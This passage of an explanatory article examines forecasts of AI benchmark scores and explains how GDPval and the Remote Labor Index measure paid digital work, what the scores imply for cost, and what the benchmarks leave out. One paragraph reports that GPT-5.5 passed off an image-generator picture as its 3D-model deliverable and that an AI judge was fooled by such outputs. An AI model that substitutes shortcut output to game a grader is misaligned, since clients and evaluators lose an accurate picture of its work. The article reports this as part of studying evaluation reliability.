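The gain from using three factors is 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.5. Forecasts improved clearly for three of the four economic benchmarks, while the gain for τ²-Bench could be due to chance.

### Why the two tests disagree

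The structural test would very probably miss a modest but real second ability. The eigenvalues of the twelve benchmarks add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would need 64% of that remainder to reach the threshold of 1.57.

Any information that reliably improves the forecast counts in the predictive test, however small the gain. For example, pupils' average marks predict their history marks fairly well. Knowing whether they are better at essays or sums might improve the forecast a little, even if that difference is too small for a factor analysis of 96 pupils to detect.

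Using three factors also improved forecasts of the other eight benchmarks, by 4.8 points on average, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. Zhu's results suggest that models differ in several small ways besides their general level of ability, but they provide little evidence that economic tasks require a separate ability.

The gain also depends on the forecasting method. The figures for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, which forecasts with a weighted sum of the inputs. Another linear method gave almost the same gain. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups with yes-or-no questions and use each group's average score as the forecast. With these methods, using the three factors instead of the average made forecasts worse by 23 and 18 points.

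A likely reason is that 96 examples are too few for trees to approximate a simple weighted sum well. The trees also did worse than ridge regression when given only the average, which makes the linear result more believable. Still, Zhu's plan did not specify the method, and a small gain that reverses with another method is not strong evidence.

The 77% matters more than the extra 3.7 points because it means that a model's average across a range of benchmarks predicts its score on a new work-like benchmark quite well, and much better than the model's age and size do. This supports the idea that broad benchmark scores reflect more than performance on the tasks tested, but with two large reservations.

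One limitation is that each forecast used eleven benchmarks that included the other three economic ones. Forecasts for Terminal-Bench v2.1 could also draw on a harder test from the same family. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would better show whether academic tests predict paid work, but Zhu notes that this has not been done yet.

The main analysis also left out MMMU-Pro, the only multi-modal benchmark on the list, because requiring it would have cut the 96 configurations to 66 at most. So the result can't show whether a model's text scores predict how well it works with images or robots.

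### How GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test work

Zhu's forecasts also predict benchmark scores, so their relevance to paid work depends on how closely those benchmarks resemble it. To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which, and typically spent over an hour on each comparison.

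The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, mostly uses jobs freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 on average. After filtering these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, each with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

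*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) and *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) give later scores for the two benchmarks.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
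| Later best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The GDPval scores include ties as well as wins. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index earlier in July. Developers have since released newer models, so all these figures may already be too low.

Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores, from 2.5% to 15.8%, came from better test conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software installed. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. These changes make the newer scores a better guide to what models can do.

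### What the scores are worth to an employer

A GDPval score of about 40% doesn't mean that a model saves 40% of the work, because someone has to check the results and redo those that fail. If $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time to review its work, $H$ the time a professional needs to do the task, and $w$ the model's success rate, the expected total is

$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

In Patwardhan and colleagues' analysis, a professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task and 109 to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time. If a professional reviews every output and redoes the failed tasks, the average total is about 360 minutes per task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it cut the total time by only 11%. With these averages, a model saves time only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. The calculation leaves out the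 consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. When other experts examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every attempt reached the cap, each success would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals' work. Many attempts probably cost less than the cap, but the $950 estimate doesn't include the time a client would need to check the work.

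Checking the work also seems hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D model.

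The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. This is somewhat reassuring for Zhu's study because the Artificial Analysis version of GDPval also relies on an AI judge, according to Brand and Burnham, and inflated scores affect a forecast of relative scores less.

Human verdicts are the better standard, but the 94.4% agreement between evaluators that Mazeika and colleagues report is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Almost every project failed in the first round, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show that the evaluators agreed on which projects deserved to pass.

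### Why experts' equals fail at freelance projects

At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 71% of GDPval comparisons, but a version of it completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A single success rate for "digital work" can't describe both results.

Part of the reason may be that a whole project, like a long computer task, has more places to fail. One project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of it. If an agent had an independent 74% chance of getting each of the six parts right, it would get all six right only about 16% of the time. One corrupted file or missing scene can make the rest useless to the client. Of the first agents' submissions, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

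If this were the main reason, agents should fail more often on longer projects, which usually have more parts. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly for projects that had taken professionals longer.

The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which language models are trained on most, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, animation and 3D work. Agents on the Index did best at writing reports, coding interactive charts, and some audio and image tasks. They often missed visible faults, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Most of the benchmarks in Zhu's analysis test work closer to GDPval's, so a forecast based on them could be accurate for office documents and far too optimistic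 for animation.

### Work that neither benchmark covers

Both benchmarks leave out physical work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication or on knowledge that people rarely write down. Neither tests responsibility for a result over a long period. The Remote Labor Index leaves out search-engine optimisation, for instance, because its results take time to appear. An accountant may have to notice in March that a figure from January was wrong and then deal with the consequences, but a test ends when the agent hands in its files.

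In both benchmarks, the agent also receives a clear goal and the information it needs. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, and finding out is part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a small part of this by shortening GDPval prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts still included the goal but left out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

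APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham review, places the relevant documents among unrelated files, as they might be on an office computer. The best model scored 30% in February 2026. That score can't be attributed to the unrelated files alone, because the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

Most of these omissions probably make models look more useful than they are, but some have the opposite effect. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser, although programming is one of the things models do best. An automation rate of 15.8% therefore does not estimate how much remote work AI can do.

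The omissions matter even more when comparing a language model with an agent that has a body. Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted factory parts with a reported success rate of 96%, but GDPval doesn't measure that, and a factory test wouldn't measure the quality of GPT-5.2 Pro's reports. Their scores can't be ranked against each other because the two systems have no tasks in common.

A fairer test would use jobs that combine physical and written work. A property inspector, for instance, walks through a flat, looks behind the furniture for damp and writes a report for the owner. A language model would need a person to carry the camera and move the furniture, so testers would have to record how much that person did and decided. A robot might do the inspection alone but write a poor report. Testers should score the inspection, the report and the whole job separately, so that partial credit doesn't hide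 unfinished jobs.
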